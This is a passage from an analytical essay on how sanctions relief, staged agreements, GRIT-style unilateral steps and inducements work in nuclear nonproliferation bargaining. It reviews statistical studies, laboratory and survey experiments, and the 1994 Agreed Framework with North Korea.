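A snapback that restores every sanction at once is also too drastic for small violations. The sender will hesitate to wreck the agreement over one of them, so the target can cheat a little at a time. If the sender does restore them all, the target loses its remaining reason to comply. Schelling saw a similar difficulty with foreign aid, where recipients may not believe a threat to cut off everything but may well believe that each small misuse will cost them a small part of the money. In the worked example, a proportionate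 snapback would take back relief worth 3 for each part worth 2 that the target rebuilt.

### Partial compliance

Sometimes a target carries out most of a step and then stops. If the sender provides no relief, a target that fell short by accident fares no better than one that never tried. Relief in proportion to what the target completed avoids this, but the target may then do only the easy part.

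Suppose that one part of the programme consists of ten machines, five old ones worth 0.5 in total and five new ones worth 1.5. The relief for this step is worth 3 and is given in proportion to the number of machines surrendered, so each machine earns 0.3. The target receives 1.5 for surrendering the old machines, which are worth only 0.5. It would also receive 1.5 for the new ones, but that is what they are worth, so it has no reason to hand them over. The sender could offer more for the new machines, or provide the relief only when all ten are gone and allow extra time for honest delays. Proportional relief works if inspectors measure what the sender cares about, which is seldom the number of machines.

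### Unilateral steps that invite a response

A schedule does not help governments that are each waiting for the other to make the first concession. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, the psychologist Charles Osgood (1983) set out ten rules for breaking this deadlock. He had devised the strategy in the early 1960s and called it GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction".

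Under GRIT, one government announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other side to respond, and carries out the step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing. The next step can be larger if the other side responds. Otherwise, the government keeps taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear and conventional forces to answer an attack, and it spreads its steps over different regions and activities to avoid weakening itself much in any one of them. Osgood warns against opening with a large and sudden concession because an opponent could take it for weakness.

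Unlike a strict exchange, GRIT lets the opponent choose its response, because Osgood thought that specifying one would sound like a demand and imply a threat. He also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as its own voluntary response. GRIT also differs from a road map, which lists the steps in advance. In his 1962 book, quoted in an article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Osgood called GRIT "more like courtship than marriage" and wanted each initiative to be unpredictable until it was announced.

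Unilateral steps don't require the two sides to agree on what counts as an equal concession, a question that can take up much of a negotiation. In *Just GRIT and Bear It*, Bidgood suggests that such steps could therefore suit asymmetric arms control, where the parties limit different things.

The first step in GRIT is unconditional, but the size of later steps depends on the response. In the worked example, a sender that gave relief worth 0.5 six times and got nothing back would have lost 3, as much as it risks in one step of the staged deal. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes the steps as small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These aims conflict because a hostile government can make a small, reversible gesture as easily as a sincere government can, so the target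 learns little from it.

GRIT also fits badly with sanctions. Osgood held that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility, so a government has to signal a complete change of policy at the start, but Cortright and Lopez want at least a latent threat behind every incentive. A sender could still ease existing sanctions as a GRIT step, but threatening new ones at the same time would break Osgood's rule. The best-known trial, which began with President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963, involved two superpowers that could each retaliate, so it is a poor guide to what a small country under sanctions would do.

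### Stalling and interim freezes

Staged agreements take time, and a target that is still building its weapon may negotiate only to gain that time. Suppose the programme in the worked example gains 0.5 in value every month. After eight months of talks it is worth 12, so relief worth 12 no longer gives the target a reason to give it up. Starting the steps early does not help if they are too far apart. If each step removes 2, a step every two months shrinks the programme, because it grows by only 1 between steps. With a step every six months, the programme grows by 3 between steps and ends up larger.

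The usual reply is an interim freeze, in which the target stops work for a limited period, the sender provides a little relief, and they negotiate the rest while the programme stays at 8. The 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran served as such a freeze before the final agreement of 2015. A freeze works only if it covers whatever makes the programme more valuable. If inspectors watch one plant while engineers carry on at a secret one, the programme still advances. A freeze also leaves earlier work in place, so if Bas and Coe are right that a nearly finished programme brings a more generous deal, the target has a reason to rush ahead before it agrees to stop.

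Once a freeze is working, delay may start to favour the sender. The programme stands still while most of the sanctions keep hurting the target, so the sender can drag out the talks with little harm to itself. More generous interim relief would correct this, but if it is too generous, the target will be content with the freeze and dismantling will never begin.

States may also stall when nobody is building anything. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models an agreement in two phases, in which states first bargain over the terms and then decide repeatedly whether to keep to them. If states care more about the future, they have more to lose by cheating, which makes the agreement easier to enforce. But they also give more weight to the years they will live under the terms, so they have more reason to hold out for better ones. A freeze that lapses after six months should therefore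 be easier to agree on, unless both sides expect its terms to carry over into the final deal.

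## Statistical studies of sanctions and inducements

The best-known success rate for sanctions comes from Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990). They judged 40 of 115 attempts between 1914 and 1990 successful, or about a third. They scored each case out of four on how far the sender got what it wanted and out of four on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. A case could therefore count as a success when the target gave way only in part, if the sanctions had contributed enough. In a later edition covering 204 cases, the rate was 34 percent.

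In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. Of the rest, he concluded that military force had settled 18, that in eight the target never made the concession, that six were not economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. By his count, the success rate is below 5 percent.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a success. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott asked whether sanctions had helped, while Pape asked whether they can replace force, so he gave them no credit when something else explained the outcome better. Pape's rule can undercount sanctions that are part of a mixed strategy. If sanctions, offers and the fear of invasion all pushed Libya to disarm in 2003, a researcher who asks whether each was enough by itself could credit none of them.

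### Newer data, and how sanctions end

*The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. The database's website lists 223 of them as new in the latest release.

The added cases show how sanctions have changed. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier. More than 60 percent of cases in the 1950s were meant to change a specific policy, but this share had fallen below 10 percent by the 2020s, when the defence of human rights had become the most common declared aim. About 80 percent of current sanctions regimes do not restrict trade and instead use measures such as financial restrictions and travel bans. A success rate from the era of trade embargoes is therefore a poor guide to whether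 a modern asset freeze will work.

The database also records why each sanction ended, which matters because a sender may lift sanctions when the target complies, when the two sides settle, or when the sender gives up. Many sanctions end quickly, but Felbermayr and colleagues find that 5.4 percent of those begun in the 1950s are still in force. Researchers have to decide how to count such cases. If 30 of 100 sanctions have succeeded, 40 have failed and 30 continue, the success rate is 30 percent when the continuing cases count as failures and 43 percent when they are left out.

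Scholars have not become more optimistic about sanctions as they have gathered more data. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to argue that sanctions would force it out within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, nearly all scholars in both fields expected sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to make Russia withdraw its army.

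### Threats that work before sanctions begin

Databases that record only imposed sanctions leave out targets that gave in when threatened. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset was built to include them. Kwon (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Carrots*, uses TIES but excludes cases without an explicit threat, which leaves 822. The threat succeeded in 266 of these cases (32 percent).

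This success rate for threats is additional to the older success rate for sanctions, though the two figures are similar. If senders carried out every threat that failed, and a third of the remaining targets then gave way, threats and sanctions together would have worked in about 55 percent of cases. Studies that record threats also find that targets concede more in disputes that end at the threat stage than in those that go on to sanctions.

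In a game-theoretic model by Lacy and Niou, sanctions that are likely to work do so when they are threatened, but a sender must sometimes impose sanctions that are unlikely to work.

Selection can also hide what makes sanctions effective. Suppose sanctions backed by an international institution hurt more than those a single country imposes. Many targets would then give in as soon as the institution threatened them, and those that were actually sanctioned would be unusually stubborn. A researcher who looked only at those cases would conclude that institutions make little difference. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by analysing threats and imposed sanctions separately. It also tests whether each result holds when the other variables in the model change. For both threats and imposed sanctions, success was consistently more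 common when international institutions were involved and when the costs to the target were severe. Most other factors mattered only in some sets of cases, which probably explains why earlier studies disagreed so much.

### When the sender makes the offer

Peterson (2024), in *Identifying Positive Sanctions*, notes that scholars have a large literature on punitive sanctions but pay less attention to rewards. Kwon is one of the few to study when rewards are offered, and concludes that the timing matters a great deal. Offers made together with a threat raise the chance that the target complies, but offers first made after sanctions are in place lower it.

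The reasoning is that a sender using only threats gives up almost nothing if the target gives in, so it is tempted to threaten sanctions it does not intend to impose. A sender that also promises a reward has to provide it if the target gives in. It therefore gains less from bluffing, so the target has more reason to take the threat seriously.

Once sanctions begin, the sender's own costs build up and its voters may tire of the deadlock. If it then makes an offer it had not mentioned before, the target may conclude that the sender wants a way out, and wait for the sanctions to end. Kwon's example is China after 1989. The United States offered to support resuming suspended World Bank and Japanese loans if China let the dissident Fang Lizhi leave the country, and Beijing could have read this as a sign that the sanctions were weakening. The example is awkward, though, because China did let Fang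 leave in 1990.

To test the argument, Kwon matched cases where the sender made an offer with similar cases where it did not, then estimated how much an offer changed the chance of success at each stage. Offers counted only if they were conditional on a concession. The results held up under a method designed for rare events, and the harmful effect of late offers remained when Kwon dropped cases without an explicit threat.

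Such offers are rare, so a few cases can change the measured success rate. The United States appears to account for 16 of the offers made with threats and 23 of those made under sanctions, and no other sender appears to account for more than four at either stage. If two of the 16 American cases had turned out differently, the success rate for the 16 would have changed by more than 12 percentage points.

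Selection is the bigger worry, because senders choose which targets receive offers. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 targets, of which 40 are ready to settle and 60 are stubborn. Offers have no effect, and 70 percent of the ready targets and 10 percent of the stubborn ones comply whatever the sender does. If senders make offers to 30 ready targets and 10 stubborn ones, 55 percent of the targets with an offer comply, against 20 percent of those without. If they instead make offers to 10 ready targets and 30 stubborn ones, the figures are 25 percent with an offer and 40 percent without. Comparing these rates would make offers look very helpful in the first case and harmful in the second.

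This could produce both of Kwon's findings if early offers go mostly to ready targets and late ones to stubborn ones, as Drezner's account of how senders treat adversaries would suggest. Matching removes measurable differences, such as how much the target trades with the sender, but nobody has a measure of how stubborn a government is. Kwon also notes that a sender that has already decided to lift its sanctions may make an offer to extract a token concession and save face, in which case the sanctions' failure would have led to the offer rather than the other way around.

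Even if the finding is right, it applies only to senders that first make offers after imposing sanctions. Kwon did not count an offer made under sanctions if the sender had already made offers at the threat stage, reasoning that the target then knew from the beginning to expect both. The finding therefore doesn't apply to a road map that promised relief from the start, or to a sender that delivers relief on schedule while its other sanctions continue. TIES also covers disputes of every kind, and a government may be far more willing to give up a tariff than a weapon.

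### Deterring new nuclear programmes

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* is the main statistical study of selection in nuclear nonproliferation. It uses a sample of countries from around the world between 1950 and 2000, Miller's own list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He reasoned that states which depend heavily on the United States for trade and security have more to lose from American sanctions. If the threat of sanctions works, these states should no longer start nuclear programmes once it becomes credible, and only states with little to lose should still do so.

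Miller finds support for this from the late 1970s onwards. Sanctions can deter new programmes and still fail against existing ones because the governments that go ahead are the insulated, inward-looking ones that sanctions hurt least.

States that depend on the United States are often its allies, so they may have stayed away from the bomb because they felt protected. The timing counts somewhat against this explanation, since many of them were just as protected in the 1960s, before Congress wrote the sanctions into law. But the threat of sanctions was not the only change in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main suppliers of nuclear technology tightened their export rules a few years later. Miller himself thinks that dependent states are also more receptive to the norms the United States promotes, which makes the effect of sanctions harder to isolate.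 At least one government, South Korea's, did give way under an explicit American threat, though it had already started a weapons program.

The result also matters for bargaining. If sanctions do little harm to the states that still build weapons, lifting them is worth little to those states. Relief alone will then seldom persuade them to give up a weapons programme, so the sender needs to offer something else.

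### Rolling back existing programmes

Drawing on three case studies, Reardon argues that both sanctions and rewards work by strengthening the people inside the target who favour compliance. He finds that either can do this with an ally, although rewards are more likely to secure lasting cooperation, and that the advantage of rewards is larger with an adversary. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and Reardon himself called for a broader test.

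Cone (2017), in *Think positive*, used a broader data set covering five types of positive inducement and three types of negative inducement. She reports that the positive ones are generally more effective at getting leaders to reverse nuclear activity. But this was an opinion article about North Korea and she gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much more effective they are, or compared with what. She also cites the political scientist Rupal Mehta, who credits positive inducements with bringing Iran to its 2015 deal.

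Reardon and Mehta compare rewards as a group with punishments as a group. Petrovics, in *The Right Tool for the Job*, objects that grouping them can credit a useless reward with what a better one achieved. Using data from 1945 to 2012, she examined ten policies separately and looked at what states with nuclear weapons programmes did in the year after each was used.

Petrovics measured success by changes at individual plants, whereas most earlier studies recorded only large steps, such as when a state began to pursue a weapon and when it acquired one. Using a list of 254 plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, she counted a roll-back if a state closed or scaled down a plant, and an expansion if it built, reopened or enlarged one. This measure includes changes that are missing from the older data, such as Iran's partial retreat in 2003. It also counts a pause as a success,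 even if the government starts again two years later.

The table gives her raw figures for five of the policies, as percentages of the years in which states did or did not face each one.

| Policy | Rolled back without it | Rolled back with it | Expanded without it | Expanded with it | Country-years with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1 | 6.3 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 208 |
| Military threat | 8.1 | 7.7 | 14.4 | 23.1 | 26 |
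| Civil nuclear cooperation | 5.1 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 401 |
| Limited defence agreement | 6.3 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 234 |
| Foreign aid | 9.2 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 323 |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best, that one-off payments such as aid do not, and that coercion often backfires. She thinks this is because the target also judges its own safety by each policy. A sender that signs a long-term agreement on nuclear energy looks less dangerous, while one that makes threats gives the target another reason to want a bomb.

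Her regression, which controls for all ten policies and the period, supports only part of this. Civil nuclear cooperation multiplies the odds of a roll-back by about 1.8. Military clashes multiply the odds of a roll-back by about 2.8 and of an expansion by about 1.9, which fits the idea that force is a gamble. But nuclear sanctions have no measurable effect on either outcome, so the claim that they backfire is based only on a raw difference of two percentage points. The high figure for military threats comes from only 26 country-years, six of which ended in expansion.

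The makeup of the sample is a more serious problem. The appendix lists 103 years in which a state rolled back, and 58 of them belong to the United States (19 alone), Russia, Britain, France and China. The other states account for only 45, but the comparisons in the table rest on about 77 roll-backs, so at least 32 of those must come from the five established nuclear powers. When one of these countries closes an old plutonium plant, it usually has more plutonium than it needs. It has not been persuaded to give up nuclear weapons, so its behaviour is a poor basis for advice on North Korea.

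The result for nuclear cooperation also depends on which comparison is used. States that sign such agreements may differ from those that don't in many ways, including how badly they want a weapon. When Petrovics addresses this by comparing each state only with itself, in years with and without an agreement, the estimated effect shrinks and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. She replies that this method leaves too few observations for each state, and that it is implausible that foreign policy has no effect at all. She may be right about the lack of data, but then the comparison also can't rule out that friendlier states sign the agreements and would have rolled back anyway.

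An earlier version of the work, Petrovics's slides *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, left out the five established powers and used a different model. It estimated that a nuclear cooperation agreement made a roll-back 6.4 times as likely relative to no change, but also made an expansion 5.4 times as likely. For nuclear sanctions, the figures were 2.1 and 3.7. Cooperation still did better than sanctions, but these estimates don't support the later version's claim that it carries no risk of expansion. That risk may not be surprising, since these agreements supply nuclear technology. The largest estimate for roll-back, 18.7, was for agreements with a rival, which is consistent with Reardon's view that rewards do most for adversaries.

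Petrovics also used the later model to predict how Iran and North Korea would have responded in 2005 to a package of nuclear cooperation, a defence agreement and closer diplomatic ties. She estimates that the package would have raised the odds of roll-back by more than 40 percent for Iran and 25 percent for North Korea. These figures are extrapolations from the regression, in which two of the three parts of the package have no clear effect on roll-back. The increases are also small in absolute terms. If a state has an 8 percent chance of rolling back in a given year, raising the odds by 40 percent brings that chance to about 11 percent.

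All of these estimates cover effects only one year ahead. If sanctions wore down a government over a decade, the data would show ten years of little change and then a roll-back, which could appear to result from whatever the sender offered in the last year. This makes offers look more effective, because senders often make them when a deal is already close. Petrovics acknowledges that slower effects may be hidden.

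In the slides, Petrovics responds to the worry that rewards encourage new weapons programmes. He points out that nuclear cooperation and diplomatic recognition are open to any state that abides by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a government doesn't have to start a programme to get them. This removes most of the incentive to copy states that were rewarded, as long as the reward is no greater than what a compliant state could have had.

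### Do security guarantees reduce proliferation?

A state protected by a nuclear power has less need for its own nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber tested this in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), using statistical analysis and a study of South Korea, and concluded that guarantees make the states that receive them less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Selection can also bias estimates of how well guarantees work, in either direction. Great powers tend to protect states in danger, which are also the states most likely to want a bomb, so a simple comparison of states with and without guarantees could make guarantees look less effective than they are. But great powers can also refuse to protect a government they expect to cheat, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are.

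Petrovics's figures on defence agreements concern a later stage, when the state already has a weapons programme. The agreements she classes as limited include promises not to attack, which are closer to what a state might offer an adversary. In the raw data, limited agreements are associated with twice as many roll-backs. In the main regression the effect is positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and in one of her alternative models they are associated with more expansion. The data on these agreements begin only in 1980, and states that sign a limited agreement have often signed a broader one too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The earlier slides show no clear effect of military alliances in general, and more expansion among states allied to weak partners.

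Bleek and Lorber's result is therefore the stronger evidence, but it concerns promises to protect allies. An ally can see its protector's troops and bases on its own soil, and the protector would also suffer if the promise failed. A government that has spent years under sanctions would instead get a written promise from the country it most fears, and the statistics include very few such cases.

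## Laboratory and survey experiments

Experiments avoid the selection problem that troubles the statistical studies, because chance decides which participants face a reward and which face a penalty.

### Rewards and punishments between two players

Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2002), in *The Carrot or the Stick*, used a game in which one player, the proposer, offers to split $2.40 with another, the responder. In the simplest version, the game ends there. In the other three, the responder can respond to the offer by paying to change the proposer's earnings. One version lets the responder raise them, another lets the responder lower them, and the third allows either. Nobody meets the same partner twice, so a responder who pays to reward or punish can't expect anything in return.

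Many responders spent the money anyway. The possibility of a reward did little by itself to make proposers more generous, and the possibility of punishment did somewhat more. When responders had both options, proposers offered much more. The researchers were surprised that responders' willingness to reward also depended on whether they could punish.

This experiment provides the most direct laboratory support for using rewards and fines together. A plausible reason is that each affects a different part of the proposer's choice. A proposer who fears only a fine will offer just enough to avoid it, and one who hopes only for a reward may prefer to keep the money. When both are possible, a low offer risks a fine and a generous one may earn a reward. But the rules forbade the players to talk, so no responder could promise a reward or threaten a fine. The proposers were reacting to what they expected,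 so the experiment can't show whether stating the terms in advance, as a conditional offer does, helps.

Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a game in which one player sends another a wage, and the second decides how much to cooperate in return. Some of the first players could publicly commit to a punishment beforehand. Players who had the power to punish sent lower wages, and because people tend to repay trust with cooperation, they got less cooperation back. In some versions, cooperation was lower than it would have been without punishment. Punishment that the first player couldn't commit to beforehand was ineffective even when it was fairly strong. Strong punishment combined with a public commitment worked best.

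So the threat of punishment can displace rewards as well as reinforce them. This didn't happen in the first game, perhaps because responders had no wage to cut. Governments can cut what they offer, and one with a powerful sanctions law may well put less effort into its offers.

### Rewards and punishments in groups

Most laboratory research on this subject uses a different game, in which each member of a group is tempted to let the others contribute. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and shares it out equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends up with 25. Either a fine of 6 for holding back or a bonus of 6 for contributing would remove the temptation.

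In theory, then, a fine and a bonus of the same size should work equally well. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from games of this kind and found roughly equal effects. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards raised it by 0.51. If players' contributions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 means that the average player who faced punishment contributed more than about three-quarters of those who did not. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the reward estimate is less certain because only 33 of the results concern rewards.

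Whether the players would meet again mattered much more than which incentive they faced:

| | Punishment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Players meet once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Repeated game | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Incentive is free to give | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Incentive is costly to give | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The 0.16 figure is too small to distinguish from zero. Governments deal with one another for decades, so the repeated games match their situation better. The results of those games are mildly encouraging for staged agreements.

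The effect of cost is harder to apply. Balliet and colleagues suggest that when someone pays to reward or fine others, players take it as a sign that the person cares about the group. They leave that explanation untested, and I doubt it would carry over to sanctions. A government whose economy is shrinking is unlikely to decide that its enemy is public-spirited just because the enemy is losing money too. It might instead conclude that the enemy is determined.

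The effects also varied widely between countries. Punishment had an effect of 1.27 in Australia and 0.62 in the United States, but practically none in Russia. In some places, players who contributed little fined those who contributed a lot. More than half of the 187 results come from the United States and the Netherlands, so the averages are a poor guide to how people elsewhere would respond.

Fines that increase cooperation do not always leave a group richer. Players pay to impose fines and lose money when fined, so in games of ten rounds or fewer the fines can cost more than the extra cooperation earns. Groups that play longer tend to recover the loss, partly because they come to need fewer fines.

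Balliet and colleagues left out experiments that combined rewards and punishments, as well as all bargaining games, so their work can't confirm or refute the result of Andreoni and colleagues. The free-rider games also assume that everyone gains if everyone complies. That assumption is fair for a treaty in which several states accept the same limit, but much less so when a powerful state asks a weaker one to disarm.

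Most research on the order of incentives is done outside the laboratory. "First carrot, then stick", by Chen and colleagues, is a mathematical model of a population in which an institution rewards cooperators while they are rare, then switches to punishing holdouts once most people cooperate. Suppose the institution has 100 points to spend on 100 players. When only 10 cooperate, it can give each of them 10 points. When 90 cooperate, it can give each of them little more than 1 point, but 100 points is enough to impose a fine of 10 on each of the 10 holdouts.

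This is a good argument for rewarding the first states to join an agreement and penalising the last holdouts. It doesn't apply to a single target, because the saving comes from changes in the number of players on each side. It therefore doesn't contradict Drezner's prediction that a sender will threaten an adversary first and offer it a reward later.

### How the target's public reacts

Lee (2021), in *Carrots or Sticks?*, surveyed 1,502 people in China, chosen to represent an American adversary, 1,624 in India, a neutral country, and 1,530 in South Korea, an ally. Respondents read an invented report in which American intelligence accused their country of a violation. In one version, the country was stockpiling cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, despite having joined the treaty that bans them. In the other, it was mistreating political dissidents. In both versions,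 the government refused to change its policy.

Lee randomly varied the US response to the refusal. The United States threatened to sanction an export industry, threatened to cut off aid given since 1994, offered new annual aid, or offered to lift sanctions imposed in 1994. A control group read about no threat or offer. To make the sums comparable, Lee tied them to about 10 million jobs in China and India and 500,000 in South Korea. Respondents then rated their support for their government's refusal on a seven-point scale.

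The offer of new aid reduced support for the refusal in India, in South Korea and in the three countries combined. The offer to lift sanctions reduced it only in India. Neither threat had a statistically significant effect in any country, and no treatment had one in China.

Lee concludes that inducements work better than sanctions, and that sanctions provoke nationalism and rally people behind their government. The surveys support the first claim in two of the three countries. The second claim relies on respondents' written explanations of their ratings, such as one person's answer that "We must not be led by the nose by others."

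Respondents who read the threats did not, on average, back the refusal more than the control group did, as they should have if the threats had rallied people. Most of the estimates pointed slightly the other way. But the control group had also read an American accusation against their country, which may have been enough to annoy them. Several of the nationalist comments were complaints about American intelligence reports, not sanctions. The surveys therefore suggest only that threats failed to persuade people, not that they backfired. Cebul and colleagues also found no sign in their experiment that a more credible threat increases public resistance.

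The claim that offers help leaders save face also comes from the written answers. Some respondents who read about aid treated it as a trade, and some said that changing a bad policy in return for economic benefits would not make their government weak. That fits Downes's view that senders should do more to make up for a target's loss of face.

But other respondents wanted their government to take the money and return to the old policy afterwards, and some pointed out that their country knew how to build the munitions again. An offer may therefore win public support partly because people expect their government to cheat. The same public could be much less enthusiastic if the sender demanded a permanent step, such as destroying the factory.

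In China, some respondents seemed offended by the idea that their country needed American aid, and Lee suggests that a future study test an offer of investment partnerships instead. About 47 percent of the Chinese sample had an unfavourable view of the United States, and respondents with less favourable views were more supportive of the refusal. Offers may do least to win over people in the countries where the sender most needs their support.

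### The same choice without politics

Lee then tried to remove the politics altogether in an experiment with 1,191 people in India, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Participants imagined owning a marble worth 150 tokens. In the reward version, a partner would give them 150 tokens for it. In the penalty version, they had to pay the partner 150 tokens to keep it.

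In the inequality for when a target complies, V is 150 and q is 1. R is 150 and S is 0 in the reward version, and R is 0 and S is 150 in the penalty version. A participant who cared only about tokens would be indifferent in both versions, but 60.6 percent gave up the marble for the reward and 46.0 percent gave it up to avoid the penalty.

Lee also tested relief and withdrawal. In the relief version, participants had been paying 150 tokens every round to keep the marble and could stop by handing it over. In the withdrawal version, they had been receiving a gift of 150 tokens every round and would lose this gift if they kept the marble. Every participant faced all four versions, with marbles of different values. The table gives the percentage who gave up the marble.

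| Version | Marble worth 100 | Marble worth 150 | Marble worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward | 74.8 | 60.6 | 36.2 |
| New penalty | 63.8 | 46.0 | 28.8 |
| Relief from an old penalty | 64.1 | 54.8 | 38.8 |
| Withdrawal of an old gift | 62.1 | 57.7 | 43.5 |

The new reward worked better than the new penalty at every value. At 150, where the payoffs are equal, relief and withdrawal did not differ significantly. Relief also had less effect than a new reward at that value, much as it had in the surveys, which fits Pauly's point that lifting a sanction only ends a punishment. Lee offers a more mundane explanation, that the versions with a history took longer to describe and were harder to follow.

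Participants' confusion is a problem for these results. More than a third of participants chose to pay 150 tokens to keep a marble worth 100. Eight of the questions had a correct answer, and fewer than 8 percent of participants got all eight right. The tokens were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by making mistakes.

The two main versions also differ in that participants, whatever they choose, finish with something worth 150 tokens in the reward version and with nothing in the penalty version. They may have been more willing to comply with a partner who was paying them than with one who was taking their tokens. A sender could benefit from this only by spending the 150 tokens.

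### The sender's own voters

Taxpayers in the sender's country may object to that expense. Lee expects that leaders would have trouble convincing them to reward bad behaviour, but the experiments covered only the target's side. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson (2017), in *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support*, ran a survey experiment on citizens' support for sanctions, but voters' tolerance for sanctions doesn't establish whether they would punish a leader for paying an adversary. Experiments on the target's public may show offers at their most attractive, since they leave out the people who have to fund them.

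### From participants to governments

Lee defends the imaginary tokens by citing research in which people made much the same choices with imaginary money as with real money. But Balliet and colleagues found that punishment in their games had an effect of 0.75 when players earned real money and 0.31 when they didn't. For rewards, the effects were 0.59 and 0.23, though that difference could be due to chance. Since both incentives seem to weaken without real money, comparing them may still be informative even if the size of each effect is not.

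Larger stakes could also change the comparison. Lee chose the cluster munitions treaty because few people know much about it, so most respondents probably had no strong attachment to the weapons. A government that thinks its survival depends on a nuclear programme sets V far higher, and an offer that sways people over cluster munitions might not sway that government.

Laboratory players also know what each choice will bring them and can trust the experimenter to deliver it. This makes the marble task a clean test of whether rewards and penalties are interchangeable, but it removes the assurance dilemma, which is a large part of a real target's problem. Survey respondents had more room to doubt such promises. One, explaining a rating, objected that the United States had not given up its own cluster munitions and added, "Look at what happened to Gaddafi", the Libyan leader who had disarmed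 and was later overthrown.

Finally, Lee's respondents were judging a refusal their government had already announced, so anyone who favoured the deal had to oppose the government. Some people in China may have been reluctant to do that in a survey, which could help explain why no treatment had a measurable effect there. Citizens also don't decide arms policy. Where leaders worry about public opinion, though, the results from India and South Korea suggest that an offer of aid can make a concession easier to defend at home. That helps a leader who already wants a deal, but it gives one who wants to keep the weapon little reason to give it up.

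## The North Korean negotiations, 1994 to the present

North Korea and the United States have been bargaining over North Korea's nuclear weapons since 1993. They announced deals in 1994, 2005, 2007, 2012 and 2018, and failed to reach another in 2019. The deals that set a schedule all began with a pause in the programme and left dismantling for later, and none lasted long enough to reach that stage.

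When the bargaining began, North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and two much larger reactors under construction. In 1993, after inspectors questioned how much plutonium it had extracted, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The Agreed Framework

The two governments signed the *Agreed Framework* in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze all of these plants within a month and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitor them. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. It would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was running. Both sides would reduce trade barriers within three months and later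 open offices in each other's capitals. The United States would also give a formal assurance against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

North Korea therefore moved first, but it could reverse that step. The harder steps were tied to the reactor project. North Korea had to satisfy inspectors about its past plutonium only when a significant part of the project was complete, and to finish dismantling its old plants only when the whole project was. The Congressional Research Service (2001) pointed out that this delayed both steps by at least five years. Meanwhile, the spent fuel stayed in North Korea. Alvarez (2020), an American official who visited the site, estimated that it contained enough plutonium for perhaps five or six weapons. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution complained that Washington had overlooked a flagrant treaty violation and rewarded it with a multibillion-dollar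 package.

The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to deliver the oil and build the reactors. KEDO was short of money from the start. In *Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea Under the Agreed Framework*, Jones (1999) told Congress that oil shipments had been irregular for the first three years because KEDO could not always pay for them. In March 1998 its American director told the Financial Times (1998) that KEDO was $47 million in debt and that shipments would soon stop without new contributions.

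The oil deliveries continued. The United States had promised 150,000 tons in the first year and 500,000 tons in each later year, or 3.15 million tons by October 2001. In its annual report, KEDO (2002) put deliveries by the end of 2001 at about 3.10 million tons, and the rest arrived in February 2002, four months late. North Korea seems to have used the oil mostly as agreed. Jones reported that perhaps 5 percent had gone to unauthorised purposes, though broken meters and unmonitored storage tanks made this hard to check.

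The reactors were much further behind. Contractors began excavating the foundations only in September 2001, too late to finish a reactor by 2003. Funding was part of the reason. President Clinton had promised to use "the full powers of my office" to see the reactors built, but only subject to congressional approval, and by 1998 economic trouble in Seoul and Tokyo had put the funding in doubt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Nuclear Deal at Risk, U.S. Fears*. North Korea also caused some of the delay. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers from the site because it and KEDO had not agreed on their contract terms. KEDO then brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan.

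The political promises were kept little better. The United States lifted most of its trade ban in 2000, more than five years late, and the two governments never opened the offices.

### The enrichment dispute of 2002

A dispute over uranium enrichment, the alternative to plutonium for making a bomb, ended the freeze. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, American intelligence agencies thought in June 2002 that North Korea had at least a research project on enrichment, and by September they believed it had started a production programme.

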